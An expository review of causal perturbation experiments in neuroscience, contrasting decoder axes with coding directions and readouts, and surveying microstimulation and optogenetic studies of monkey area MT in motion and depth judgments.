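# Causal perturbation of neural populations along decoded coding directions

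## Decoders, coding directions and ways to stimulate neurons

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and almost every perception, decision or movement involves many neurons at once. Neuroscientists can now record hundreds or thousands of neurons together in a behaving animal. They use these recordings to fit decoders, which are statistical models that predict what the animal sees, what it is about to choose or how it will move. In a causal perturbation experiment, they also change the activity of some of the neurons, usually with electric current or light, and measure whether behavior changes.

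Suppose a decoder accurately predicts a monkey's choice between left and right from neurons in one area of its brain. Pushing the activity along the decoder's axis, toward the states that go with "right", may not make the monkey choose right more often. Accurate prediction requires only a correlation between activity and choice, and neurons can correlate with a choice without helping to cause it. *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception* (Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) sketches the simplest such case, in which the recorded neurons receive a copy of a signal that other neurons pass on to the decision.

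### Decoder axis, coding direction and readout

The population state is the list of firing rates of all the recorded neurons at one moment. With 100 neurons, the list has 100 numbers and marks a point in a space with 100 axes, one per neuron, and this point moves as the firing rates change.

A linear decoder is a weighted sum of those firing rates. To fit one, we choose a weight for each neuron so that the sum is high in one condition and low in the other as reliably as possible. The decoder axis is the arrow these weights define in the space of firing rates. The coding direction is simply the arrow from the average population state in one condition to the average in the other. The readout is the weighting of these same neurons that the rest of the brain uses to produce the behavior. Recordings are enough to compute the decoder axis and the coding direction, but not the readout, which experimenters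 can probe with stimulation. An inert direction is one along which activity can move without changing the measured behavior.

The decoder axis and the coding direction are usually different. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain why with an example of two measurement channels. The first channel records the signal of interest plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal, so the best decoder gives them weights of equal size and opposite sign, even though the second contains no signal. Decoder weights therefore serve both to pick up signal and to cancel noise, and these roles can't be distinguished by looking at a single weight.

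Haufe and colleagues use the word "filter" for the decoder's weights and "activation pattern" for the strength with which the signal appears in each channel. The two have an exact relation. Suppose activity scatters around its average in the same bell-shaped way in both conditions. The best linear decoder is then the linear discriminant,

w = Σ⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the coding direction and Σ is the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much each neuron varies, and how much each pair varies together, while the condition stays the same. Multiplying both sides by Σ gives back Δμ. The covariance of all the activity, with both conditions pooled, does the same job up to a scale factor, because the part that the difference between conditions adds to it also points along Δμ. Haufe and colleagues prove the general version: for any linear decoder with a single output, the covariance of the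 data times the weights is proportional to the pattern.

The correction can be large. In their simulations with 64 channels, the raw weights of three kinds of decoder correlated with the true pattern at between 0.44 and 0.76, and the transformed weights at 0.96 or more. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) applies the same identity to language models. Researchers commonly use the mean difference in these models as a steering vector, adding it to a model's internal activity to change its output.

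Another point in the neuroimaging paper applies to stimulation. When an experimenter controls the activity and measures the behavior, the roles of the variables change. The weights worth interpreting are then those of a model that predicts behavior from the imposed activity, which estimate the readout.

### A worked example with two neurons

Let two neurons respond to two stimuli, A and B. When the stimulus changes from A to B, the average rate of neuron 1 rises by 2 units and that of neuron 2 stays where it was, so the coding direction is (2, 0). Within each condition both neurons have a variance of 1, and their fluctuations correlate at 0.8: on trials when one fires more than usual, the other tends to as well. Putting these numbers into the formula gives

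w = Σ⁻¹ (2, 0) = (2, −1.6) / 0.36

which is proportional to (1, −0.8). This axis lies about 39 degrees away from the coding direction. It gives neuron 2 a weight four fifths the size of neuron 1's, though neuron 2 carries no signal of its own. What neuron 2 offers is an estimate of the shared noise, and subtracting it raises the decoder's accuracy from 84 percent, with neuron 1 alone, to 95 percent. Multiplying (1, −0.8) by the covariance yields (0.36, 0), which points along the coding direction again.

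Now add an animal that has to report A or B. Let its brain form a weighted sum of the two rates, with weights v, and report B when the sum exceeds some criterion. If an experimenter adds a push s to the population state, the sum changes by the dot product

v · s = v₁s₁ + v₂s₂

A brain's readout is unlikely to be exactly linear, so this is a first-order approximation that works for small pushes. For a one-unit push along the coding direction, s = (1, 0), the change is 1 if v = (1, 0) and 0 if v = (0, 1). The table also includes a one-unit push along the decoder axis and a case where the animal's brain uses the decoder's weights.

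| Readout v | Effect of push (1, 0), along the coding direction | Effect of push (0.78, −0.62), along the decoder axis | Decoder accuracy | Accuracy of an animal with only these neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.78 | 95% | 84% |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.62 | 95% | 50% |
| (0.78, −0.62) | 0.78 | 1.00 | 95% | 95% |

Decoder accuracy is the same in every row because it depends on the coding direction and the covariance, which both come from the recordings, and not on v. The effect of a push ranges from strong to none, and when v = (0, 1) a push along the decoder axis toward B makes the animal report A more often. An animal with that readout would perform at chance if it had only these two neurons. In a real brain, other neurons could support good performance, which would hide the fact that the recorded pair contributes no information about the stimulus.

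A single push measures only the component of v along s. A successful push along the decoder axis shows that the readout is not orthogonal to that axis, but it does not show that the brain uses the decoder's weights. To learn more, experimenters need to push in other directions. A useful comparison is an equally large push along a residual dimension, which is orthogonal to the fitted coding dimensions and carries little information about the task.

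### Signs of a readout in recordings

Before stimulating neurons, researchers often look for hints of the readout in recordings. The usual measure is choice probability, or how well a neuron's trial-to-trial fluctuations predict the animal's choice when the stimulus is the same. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Researchers hold the stimulus fixed because otherwise any neuron that responds to it would appear to predict the choices of an animal that does the task well.

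Choice probability can still mislead badly. In the two-neuron example with v = (0, 1), only neuron 2 influences the report. But because the two neurons fluctuate together, neuron 1 has a choice probability of about 0.88, given Gaussian noise and an unbiased criterion.

Panzeri and colleagues describe a subtler failure, in which the stimulus changes the sum of two neural signals while the decision depends on their difference. The activity then carries information about both the stimulus and the choice, but none of the stimulus information affects the behavior, because the line that best separates the stimuli is at right angles to the line that separates the choices. Averages over trials may not reveal this. They recommend checking, trial by trial, whether the animal is right more often when the neurons indicate the correct stimulus. Even that test can fail if unrecorded neurons drive the behavior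 and the recorded neurons are merely correlated with them. The reason to intervene is that setting the recorded neurons' activity experimentally breaks this correlation.

Their review includes a real example from O'Connor and colleagues (2013). Mice used their whiskers to locate a pole, and both the rate and the precise timing of spikes in touch cortex predicted the pole's position and the mouse's choice. Light pulses that raised the firing rate made mice report a pole that was not there. Giving the pulses informative timing did not increase these false reports, so the spike timing was decodable but had no effect on the mice's choices that this task could detect.

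### Measuring the effect of a push

In most of these experiments the animal sees or feels a stimulus of varying strength and reports one of two alternatives, A or B. Plotting the share of "B" reports against stimulus strength gives the psychometric curve, which is typically S-shaped, near 0 for clear examples of A and near 1 for clear examples of B. Stimulation that acts like extra evidence for B shifts the whole curve sideways. The size of this shift, in units of the stimulus, is the equivalent stimulus, meaning the change in the real stimulus that would have shifted choices as much as the stimulation did. In the two-neuron case with v = (1, 0), going from A to B moves the decision sum by 2 and the push (1, 0) moves it by 1, so the push is equivalent to half the difference between the stimuli. This unit allows comparisons across experiments whose currents and light intensities can't be compared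 directly.

A flatter curve, by contrast, means that the animal has become worse at telling the stimuli apart. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, cite Znamenskiy and Zador's work on rats that judged the frequency of sounds. Perturbing auditory cortex as a whole lowered the rats' sensitivity. Stimulating only the cortical neurons that project to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, biased choices in the direction predicted by those neurons' frequency tuning. Only the biased choices are evidence that the experimenters had moved activity along something like a coding direction.

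Experimenters can also stimulate neurons when no sensory stimulus is present and see whether the animal reports one. Romo and colleagues did this with monkeys that compared the frequencies of vibrations on the skin, and found that current in the cortex could entirely replace the vibration. Panzeri and colleagues regard such virtual sensations as evidence that the imposed activity is sufficient for the percept. They also find it appealing to test whether imposed activity can override an opposing real stimulus, because it must then outweigh all other sensory input to the brain.

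Silencing a region with a drug or light tests necessity, meaning whether the animal can still do the task without this activity. Stimulation tests sufficiency, but only in the sense that changing this activity is enough to change behavior while the rest of the brain is working. Neither result implies the other. A region may be necessary because it keeps the animal alert, without supplying any information about which option is right. Panzeri and colleagues call such a role permissive, as opposed to instructive. Jazayeri and Afraz make a similar point about a radio: if removing a transistor makes the sound noisier, it does not follow that the transistor's function was to reduce noise. Silencing can also miss a region's contribution, since it may have little effect when a second area can do the same job, even if both normally contribute. Wolff and Ölveczky (2018), in *The promise and perils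 of causal circuit manipulations*, describe a general difficulty in interpreting manipulations when a function is spread over a large network. Silencing is also too blunt to answer the question about axes, because it drives the activity of every neuron in the region toward zero and so moves the state along many directions at once.

### What each method can target

| Method | What the experimenter selects | What else it affects |
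|---|---|---|
| Microstimulation | The place of the electrode tip and the strength of the current | Neurons of every type near the tip, and fibers passing by |
| One-photon optogenetics | A genetic cell type or a projection pathway within the lit area | Most light-sensitive neurons in the lit area, often in artificial synchrony |
| Holographic stimulation | Individual neurons, by their measured responses | Neurons just above or below the targets |
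| Silencing | A region, cell type or pathway | Areas that depend on input from the silenced neurons |

Microstimulation, which passes a weak current through an electrode, is the oldest and least selective of these methods, and much of the monkey work relies on it. Optogenetics requires neurons that carry a light-sensitive protein, an opsin, which viruses or genetic engineering can supply. One-photon optogenetics shines visible light on the tissue to excite or silence the neurons that have the opsin. Experimenters can use it to target a particular cell type, but they normally cannot target one of two neighboring cells of the same type with opposite tuning, because brain tissue scatters visible light.

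Holographic stimulation uses two-photon excitation to get around the scattering. The opsin has to absorb two photons at almost the same instant, which happens at an appreciable rate only where the light is highly concentrated. A spatial light modulator shapes a laser beam into many such spots, one on each chosen neuron, while a microscope images the activity of the same tissue. Adesnik and Abdeladim (2021) write in *Probing neural codes with two-photon holographic optogenetics* that one pattern can excite tens to hundreds of neurons. The effective resolution is 5 to 10 micrometers sideways and roughly 20 to 40 in depth. Cortical neurons are so close together that a spot will often excite an unintended neighbor above or below the target, possibly in a plane that the microscope is not imaging. Light can suppress chosen neurons in the same way, but the experimenter rarely knows when a neuron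 is about to fire and so has to keep the light on. Laser power and heating therefore limit how many cells can be suppressed.

The great advantage of holographic stimulation is that experimenters can record neurons first and then choose which ones to stimulate. Adesnik and Abdeladim consider choosing neurons by their measured responses the crucial factor in most of the holographic studies where stimulating very small groups of neurons changed behavior. They also warn that activating off-target cells could produce an apparent effect or cancel a real one.

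Even so, none of these methods pushes activity exactly along the intended axis. Experimenters choose neurons or clusters for their tuning or decoder weights, and stimulating them only approximates the intended direction. The chosen neurons usually all receive similar stimulation, regardless of their weights. Excitation also only raises firing rates, whereas moving along a decoder axis such as (1, −0.8) requires lowering the rate of neuron 2. In that example, exciting only the neurons with positive weights would push activity along (1, 0), which is the coding direction and is 39 degrees off the decoder axis.

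Bounds, Sadahiro and colleagues (2023), in *All-optical recreation of naturalistic neural activity with a multifunctional transgenic reporter mouse*, tried to recreate the population states that drifting stripes had evoked in the visual cortex of awake mice. Earlier experimenters, they note, had targeted neurons by function without controlling how activity was distributed among them. For each neuron, they first found the laser power at which one light pulse evokes about one spike, then measured how the cell's fluorescence, the only signal available from imaging, grows with the number of spikes. The cosine similarity between the imposed and intended states averaged 0.70, where 1 would mean the same direction. Similarity to the states that other stripe patterns evoked was 0.32, and to shuffled versions of the target 0.46. A cosine of 0.70 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is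 more than the 39 degrees between the decoder axis and the coding direction in the two-neuron example. Some of that is presumably measurement noise, but even with such careful calibration it would be hard to show that the brain uses one of those two axes rather than the other.

### Pushes that leave the natural range

Besides choosing a direction, an experimenter has to consider whether a perturbation produces activity that the brain never produces by itself. Jazayeri and Afraz describe this geometrically. During a task, the population state visits only a small part of the space, which they call the intrinsic manifold, because connections and shared inputs make neurons vary together. An on-manifold perturbation moves the state to another point that it could have reached naturally, and an off-manifold perturbation moves it elsewhere. In the two-neuron example, adding (2, 0) to the average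 state for stimulus A gives the average state for B. Adding (0, 4) instead greatly increases neuron 2's activity without changing neuron 1's, which almost never happens naturally when their correlation is 0.8.

The distinction between on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations matters most for negative results. If an on-manifold perturbation leaves behavior unchanged, the result is informative because it suggests either that the correlation between this activity and behavior is a by-product or that controlling the behavior requires additional or different neurons. A null result from an off-manifold perturbation has more possible explanations. The area may be irrelevant, the stimulated group may be too small, or the right neurons may have received a pattern to which the rest of the brain does not respond. Jazayeri and Afraz count these among the least informative null results.

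Positive results are easier to interpret. If an off-manifold push selectively changes behavior, this suggests that the stimulated neurons contain a signal the brain uses and that the unnatural part of the push did not matter much. For example, strong stimulation of primary visual cortex makes people see phosphenes, unfamiliar flashes of light, so the activity it evokes is presumably unnatural, but in animals it still triggers eye movements. Panzeri and colleagues are more cautious. They note that an imposed pattern may drive behavior robustly but occur very rarely in normal perception, in which case the experiment exaggerates the pattern's importance. They propose weighting the results by how often each pattern arises naturally.

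Staying on the manifold is difficult, partly because a push in a random direction among 100 neurons typically has only about a tenth of its length along any one axis of interest, and this fraction shrinks as the number of neurons grows. The network also redirects pushes. Exciting one type of neuron may excite a second type it connects to. If the second type drives the behavior, the experimenter can correctly report that the stimulated neurons influence behavior but still be wrong about which neurons the readout depends on. There is also a limit in principle, because a push that looks natural for the recorded neurons is unnatural for the brain as a whole if the neurons outside the group have not changed with them.

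Many sensory areas of the monkey cortex have columns, clusters of neighboring neurons with similar tuning. Within a column, the neurons' activity already tends to rise and fall together, so the manifold is close to a single line, and raising the activity of the whole cluster moves the state roughly along it. Jazayeri and Afraz think this is why crude tools have succeeded so often, beginning with the experiments in which Salzman, Newsome and their colleagues passed current into the middle temporal area (MT), where neurons that prefer the same direction of motion are next to each other.

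## Motion and depth judgments: stimulating visual area MT

MT lies in a deep fold of the monkey's cortex, near the junction of the occipital, parietal and temporal lobes. More than 90 percent of its neurons are direction-selective. Each of these fires most for motion in its preferred direction within its receptive field, a limited part of the visual field. The preferred direction shifts in an orderly way from one column of neurons to the next, so that the columns for any one part of the visual field cover every direction. A weak current in the middle of a column should excite mostly neurons with the same preferred direction.

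When a monkey has to tell rightward from leftward motion, the coding direction from leftward to rightward consists of higher rates in the neurons that prefer rightward motion and lower rates in those that prefer leftward motion. Applying current to one column of rightward-preferring neurons produces only part of this change. If ten columns changed their average rates by equal amounts between the two stimuli, and the current raised the activity of just one of them, the cosine similarity between the change caused by the current and the coding direction would be 0.32, an angle of about 72 degrees. The stimulation is crude, but its effect has a component along the coding direction, and the experimenter knows in advance that it should favor rightward choices.

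### The random-dot task and the first stimulation experiments

Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, describe the task that most of this work uses. A monkey looks at a fixed point while dots flicker inside a circular window elsewhere on the screen. Some of the dots move together in one direction, and the rest reappear at random positions. The percentage that move together is called the coherence, and at 0 percent there is no net motion. The coherent dots move either in the preferred direction of the neurons under study or in the opposite direction, called the null direction. After one or two seconds, the dots disappear and two targets come on. The monkey reports the direction with a saccade, a rapid eye movement, to one of the targets, and gets a drink if it is correct.

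Recordings had already shown that MT carries enough information for this task. Newsome and colleagues recorded from 60 neurons in two monkeys while the animals made their judgments. For each neuron, they calculated how often an observer could judge the direction correctly by comparing the neuron's spike count with that of a hypothetical neuron that was identical but preferred the opposite direction. They defined the threshold as the coherence at which this observer would be right 82 percent of the time. For 76 percent of the neurons, this threshold was within a factor of two of the monkey's own. For one neuron, the threshold was 4.4 percent coherence, while the monkey's on the same trials was 6.1 percent.

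Lesions showed that the monkeys also needed MT to judge the direction of motion. After an injection of neurotoxin destroyed two or three square millimeters of MT, one monkey needed 3 to 8 times as much coherence as before in the affected half of the visual field. It performed as well as before in the other half, and it could still judge the orientation of stationary stripes. This monkey recovered within a week, but another, which had lost all of MT on one side, never recovered completely. Newsome and colleagues note that MT could still play only a permissive role, providing nonspecific drive to another area that works out the direction.

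Salzman, Britten and Newsome tested this with electrical stimulation. They looked for sites where the neurons' preferred direction stayed constant along at least 150 micrometers of the electrode's path, then placed the dots over the local receptive field and matched the dots' speed to the neurons' preference. On a random half of the trials, they applied 10-microampere pulses at 200 per second for as long as the dots were shown. Rewards depended only on the dots, so a monkey got no drink if it chose the direction favored by the stimulation when the dots moved the other way.

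The experimenters stimulated 62 sites in three monkeys and found statistically significant effects at 30 of them (18 of 38 in the first monkey, 9 of 16 in the second and 3 of 8 in the third). At 29 of these 30 sites, stimulation made the monkey choose the preferred direction more often. If the current had only disturbed the animals and was equally likely to bias them in either direction, 29 or more of the 30 sites would favor the preferred direction about once in 35 million attempts. Newsome and colleagues give two example sites, where the equivalent stimulus was 7.7 and 20.1 percent coherence. Both exceed the 6.1 percent at which the monkey in the recording example was already right on most trials.

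The experimenters took sites more or less as they came, so the preferred directions, and with them the positions of the targets, varied widely. The current still favored the preferred direction consistently, which it would not have done if it had simply pulled the eyes toward one place. This suggests that it acted on vision and not on the eye movements the monkeys used to answer.

### How far the current spreads

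A more serious worry is that the current reaches well beyond the chosen column, to neurons in other columns or to passing fibers. Newsome and colleagues chose a current that, according to an earlier study, directly activates neurons only within about 85 micrometers of the electrode tip. They could check the preferred direction along the electrode's path but not beside it, and they acknowledge that some experiments almost certainly affected neighboring columns. Activity could also have spread through synapses. But in primary visual cortex, columns connect mainly to others with the same preferred orientation. If MT is wired similarly, this spread would mainly recruit neurons that share the preferred direction.

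The monkeys' behavior is better evidence. In one penetration, the preferred direction reversed abruptly as the electrode advanced, and stimulating two sites 250 micrometers apart, one on each side of the reversal, biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions. When the experimenters moved the dots away from the receptive field of the stimulated neurons, the bias shrank greatly or vanished. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of stimulation in visual cortex, add that moving the electrode by about 100 micrometers could abolish the bias. Raising the current to 80 microamperes also removed it and made the monkeys worse at the task overall. A current strong enough to reach columns of every preferred direction has effects that largely cancel along the coding direction, and the remainder acts as noise.

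Stray fibers unrelated to the local column can't easily explain these results, but fibers with matching tuning are harder to rule out. The current may excite incoming axons from another area that prefer the same direction, or send spikes backward along an axon to a cell body some distance away. In either case, the experiment would still show that a motion signal drives the choice, but it would be less certain which neurons have to carry that signal.

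### Decision speed and confidence

If stimulation raises the share of "right" choices from 50 to 70 percent, the current may have added a little evidence for rightward motion on every trial, or it may have determined the answer on some trials and had no effect on the others. Ditterich and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities in 2003 by letting monkeys answer as soon as they were ready. With the current on, the monkeys chose the preferred direction a little under 40 milliseconds sooner and the null direction later, by 44 milliseconds in one monkey and 58 in the other. The delay is more informative because it occurred on trials where the current had failed to change the answer. If the current had no effect on those trials, the monkeys should have taken the usual time to respond.

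The results fit a model in which the brain takes the difference in activity between neurons that prefer one direction and neurons that prefer the other, adds it up over time and commits to a choice when the total reaches a bound. This readout weights one group positively and the other negatively, as the coding direction does. The experiment does not measure the individual weights.

Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, added a measure of confidence. On some trials, after the dots disappeared, their two monkeys could choose a third target that always gave a small reward. They took this sure bet most often when the motion was weak or brief. The researchers applied 5 to 10 microamperes at 63 sites in MT and the neighboring area MST, which also processes motion. The monkeys took the sure bet slightly less often on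 stimulated trials, whereas they should have taken it more often if the artificial activity had simply confused them.

Stimulation changed when the monkeys took the sure bet. They took it less often when the dots moved in the preferred direction and more often when the dots moved in the null direction. The whole curve relating sure bets to coherence shifted sideways, and across sites the size of this shift had a correlation of 0.87 with the shift in direction choices. Fetsch and colleagues fitted a model of accumulating evidence in which the current acted like about 11 percent extra coherence plus some added noise. They estimated these two effects from the sure bets alone, and the model then predicted the monkeys' direction choices on stimulated trials.

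Two control experiments support this interpretation. Adding coherent dots to the display instead of passing current shifted choices and sure bets in much the same way. Raising the current to 75 microamperes at eight sites made the monkeys less sensitive to motion, and they took the sure bet on 49 percent of trials instead of 45, so the method can detect a general loss of confidence.

The activity that an electrode evokes must be unnatural in several respects, such as its timing, yet the monkeys behaved almost as if they had seen more dots moving in the preferred direction. The only clear side effect of the weak current was a choice curve about 17 percent shallower. This is reassuring about off-manifold perturbations, at least in this area and task, because the unnatural part of the stimulation did little to choices or confidence beyond adding noise.

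### When real and artificial motion disagree

A task with two possible answers reveals little about how the brain combines two different motions, so Groh, Born and Newsome (1997), in *How is a sensory map read Out?*, had monkeys follow a moving target with their eyes during electrical stimulation of MT. The speed and direction of the eye movements give a continuous estimate of the motion the monkey's brain has computed. Monkeys follow a target with smooth pursuit, a slow continuous movement, and with saccades that allow for the target's motion. If the target moves right at 10 degrees per second and the current adds a signal for the same velocity, summing the two should give 20 degrees per second and averaging them should give 10. The table gives the number of experiments, out of 122, in each category.

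| Effect of the current | Smooth pursuit | Saccades |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two velocities | 55 | 70 |
| Sum of the two velocities | 6 | 2 |
| Apparent impairment of motion processing | 47 | 41 |
| No effect | 14 | 9 |

Averaging was far more common than summation, but the current often only impaired motion processing. It could also make a monkey pursue a stationary target.

The simple formula for a linear readout, v · s, fails here because it predicts that a given push always changes the outcome by the same amount and in the same direction. If the brain averages the electrically evoked signal with the visual one, the effect depends on what the monkey is looking at. Stimulation that evokes a signal for 10 degrees per second should speed up the eyes if the target moves at 5 degrees per second and slow them down if it moves at 15.

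Nichols and Newsome (2002) asked a similar question about perceptual reports. Their monkeys could report any direction by looking at the matching point on a ring around the dots, while the current signaled a direction that differed from the dots' actual direction by varying amounts. Liu and Wang (2008) recount in *A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism for Perceptual Categorical Discrimination and Veridical Judgment* that the reports suggested the brain may use both averaging and a competition in which one direction wins. Nobody recorded neural activity during this experiment, so Liu and Wang simulated it in a network of 2,048 excitatory neurons arranged by preferred direction and 512 inhibitory neurons.

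In the network model, excitatory neurons with similar preferences strengthen each other's activity, while inhibition spreads broadly. Two inputs with similar directions merge into a single peak of activity between them. If the directions are far apart, the two peaks suppress each other until one is left. At intermediate distances, the network averages the inputs on some trials, and one peak suppresses the other on the rest, which is a testable prediction. Because one circuit can produce both averaging and competition, the results do not require two separate mechanisms. The usual left-or-right task uses directions 180 degrees apart, where the model predicts competition.

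### Suppressing a column with light

If neurons in a column contribute evidence for their preferred direction, suppressing them should bias choices away from that direction. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) tested this in two monkeys in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*. They injected MT with a virus that makes neurons, mainly excitatory ones, produce Jaws, a protein that pumps chloride into the cell under red light and so keeps it from firing. They used so little light that it was effective only within 300 to 500 micrometers of the optical fiber's tip. Passing axons from neurons without the protein do not respond to light, so the objection about stray fibers applies less to this method than to electrical stimulation.

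The bias went in the predicted direction but was small. Across 23 sites, the light reduced the activity recorded near the tip by 33 percent on average, though the reduction varied widely. On trials where activity fell by more than 45 percent, choices shifted away from the preferred direction by the equivalent of 2.1 percent coherence, and sure bets shifted by the equivalent of 2.9 percent coherence. The shift in choices was about a fifth of the average effect of current in the 2014 experiment.

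The shift in choices also didn't last. In the ten sessions with at least 800 trials, it was 3.5 percent coherence early on (the first 500 trials in the example session) and 0.7 percent afterward, too little to distinguish from zero. Yet the light still suppressed the neurons. In the trials used for this comparison, it reduced their activity by 28 percent early in the session and by 40 percent later, and their direction selectivity showed no obvious change. Fetsch and colleagues conclude that the areas that read MT's activity had learned, within 10 to 40 minutes, to rely less on the affected neurons.

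A second kind of fading was faster and harder to explain. Within the first 500 trials of a session, the shift was 4.7 percent coherence for displays shorter than about 350 milliseconds, but only 0.6 percent for longer ones. Short and long displays came in random order, and the light suppressed the early part of the neural response equally in both. The animal could not tell at the start how long a display would last, so its brain can't have treated the early activity differently from the outset, and the compensation must have begun during the trial.

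Fetsch and colleagues suggest that downstream circuits detect that the suppressed activity is abnormal and rely instead on other sources, such as other parts of MT or other visual areas. They call this explanation speculative. The monkeys earned about 4 percent more reward on trials with light, which doesn't fit the simpler explanation that they learned to discount the neurons because following them reduced their reward.

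These time courses warrant caution. Most individual sessions showed no reliable effect when analyzed whole, and the experimenters noticed the fading while collecting the data rather than predicting it in advance. The difference between short and long displays was only marginally significant for choices (p = 0.04), though stronger for confidence. It is also unclear whether compensation is specific to suppression. Salzman and colleagues had reported that the effect of current waned over a session, which they attributed to fatigue, damage or a shifting electrode. But the effect stayed constant in stimulation data that the Fetsch group had collected earlier from one of the same monkeys.

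Still, these results give a strong reason to be cautious about negative findings. Someone who had used only long displays and pooled whole sessions would have concluded that these neurons contribute almost nothing to the judgment. Katz and colleagues silenced a much larger part of MT with a drug and found a large effect on performance, perhaps because fewer similar neurons were left to take over.

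### Depth signals in the same neurons

Most MT neurons also carry information about binocular disparity, the slight difference in where an object's image falls on the two retinas. Disparity arises because the two eyes see the object from slightly different positions, and it indicates whether the object is nearer or farther than the point the animal is looking at. Neurons with strong disparity tuning occur in patches of MT, where they form columns that interleave with the direction columns.

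Neurons tuned to disparity may not contribute to depth perception. Cicmil and Krug point out that some visual neurons respond consistently to disparities in "anti-correlated" images, which produce no coherent impression of depth. DeAngelis, Cumming and Newsome (1998) had the same doubt when they applied current to disparity-tuned sites in MT. The current biased monkeys' judgments of near and far toward the neurons' preferred disparity, so the monkeys used the signal to judge depth.

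DeAngelis and Newsome (2004), in *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, tested whether the same neurons also contributed to judgments of motion. They stimulated 102 sites in three monkeys during the random-dot direction task. Every site was in a part of MT with strong direction tuning, and for the main comparison they presented the dots at a disparity that excited the local neurons almost maximally. They rated disparity tuning on an index from 0 (none) to 1 (very strong).

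In two of the monkeys, stimulation affected direction judgments less at sites with stronger disparity tuning (correlations of −0.69 and −0.52). Its effect was equivalent to 38.7 percent coherence at one site with a disparity tuning index of 0.37, but it had no measurable effect at another with an index of 0.87. The third monkey showed no such relation (a correlation of −0.025), and stimulation often biased its choices even at strongly disparity-tuned sites.

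Differences in the quality of direction information do not seem to explain why disparity-tuned sites behaved differently. DeAngelis and Newsome did not have time to measure full direction tuning curves at each stimulation site, but they had 571 other recordings from MT, in which the strength of direction tuning was unrelated to the strength of disparity tuning (r = 0.09). At the stimulation sites themselves, the preferred direction varied no more around strongly disparity-tuned neurons than around other neurons, and peak responses were no weaker.

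The tissue at these sites was not simply insensitive to current. One of the two monkeys later also did a depth task, and the pattern reversed. Stimulating sites with strong disparity tuning had large effects on depth judgments, while stimulating the sites that had affected motion judgments had little or no effect. So stimulation at sites of this kind barely affected motion judgments, even though a decoder could read direction from them, but it did affect depth judgments.

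DeAngelis and Newsome think the monkeys used different strategies. Neurons with little disparity tuning respond well to dots at any depth, so a monkey can do the task by relying on them alone. The third monkey seems to have used every column that the dots excited. It also performed best, with a threshold of 16.1 percent coherence, compared with 21.5 and 22.8 percent for the others. Different wiring might also explain the pattern, but then the outputs of MT would have to differ between the third monkey and the other two. These results may also account for some of the sites where Salzman, Britten and Newsome found no effect, since they did not measure disparity tuning and presented all their dots at zero disparity.

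The effect of stimulating a site could change within a session, depending on the disparity of the dots. At one site with moderate disparity tuning, stimulation had an effect equivalent to 17 percent coherence when the dots were at the preferred disparity. The effect disappeared when the experimenters changed the disparity and returned to 17 percent when they restored it. Across the 65 data sets that allowed this comparison, the effect tended to depend more on the dots' disparity at sites with stronger disparity tuning, though the correlation was modest (r = 0.37).

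Krug and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions*, designed a stimulus for which neither a motion signal nor a depth signal is enough alone. Two transparent sheets of dots move in opposite directions, one in front of the other, so that they look like a rotating cylinder. The direction of rotation depends on which sheet is in front. A pure rightward signal should not favor either rotation, because one sheet moves right in both cases, and a pure "near" signal should not either. Only a signal for a combination, such as rightward motion in front, should bias the answer. Cicmil and Krug report that stimulation shifted the monkeys' judgments toward the combination that the local neurons preferred. The readout must therefore preserve the pairing of motion and depth, at least for this task.

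### Tasks and training that change MT's role

Cicmil and Krug report that Uka and DeAngelis (2006) stimulated disparity-tuned sites in MT while monkeys performed two depth tasks. In the coarse task, the monkeys judged large differences in depth, relative to the point they were looking at, in a display with visual noise. In the fine task, they judged small differences in depth between a patch and the ring around it. Stimulation biased the coarse judgments but not the fine ones, although some MT neurons were sensitive enough to account for the monkeys' performance in the fine task.

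Uka and DeAngelis suggest that the kind of disparity matters. Most MT neurons respond to absolute disparity, measured from the point of fixation, while the fine task depends on relative disparity, the difference between two neighboring parts of the image. If a patch and its surrounding ring both move closer to the viewer, their relative disparity can stay the same, but the MT neurons will change their firing. A decoder trained on a fixed arrangement would not encounter that problem, so it could be accurate in the laboratory even if the signal it uses is of little use to the animal.

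Fine discriminations may require weighting neurons differently than coarse ones, even when the relevant signal is available. Jazayeri and Movshon (2007) explain why for motion direction. The most useful neurons for telling left from right are those that prefer left and right. For judging whether motion is slightly to one side of a boundary or the other, the most useful neurons prefer directions moderately to either side of the boundary, because their firing rates change steeply near it. A neuron that prefers the boundary direction itself fires at about the same rate on both sides. We therefore shouldn't expect the same stimulation to have the same effect in both tasks.

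Training can also alter the readout. Cicmil and Krug cite evidence that as monkeys get better at detecting weak motion, neurons' responses to motion change in parietal cortex but not in MT. If MT's signals stay the same, the improvement presumably comes from a change in how other areas use them.

Chowdhury and DeAngelis (2008) found that silencing MT severely impaired monkeys' coarse depth judgments at first, but that after the monkeys had trained on a fine depth task, signals from MT no longer contributed to the coarse task (summarized in Wallisch and Movshon, 2008, *Structure and Function Come Unglued in the Visual Cortex*). Chowdhury and DeAngelis found no change in the disparity tuning of MT neurons that could explain the difference. Plausibly, the monkeys learned from the fine task to rely on areas better suited to relative disparity, and kept using those areas for the coarse task. Wallisch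 and Movshon think the finding casts doubt on the practice of assigning a fixed function to each visual area.

MT's role in judging motion, the signal for which it is best known, also seems to depend on training. *The contribution of area MT to visual motion perception depends on training* (Liu and Pack, 2017) reports that inactivating MT could either impair monkeys' motion judgments or have little detectable effect, depending on how the animals had trained. Stimulating MT likewise either biased the judgments or only added noise. The paper's analysis of neural and behavioral data suggests that training changes whether the judgments draw more on MT or on lower-level visual areas.

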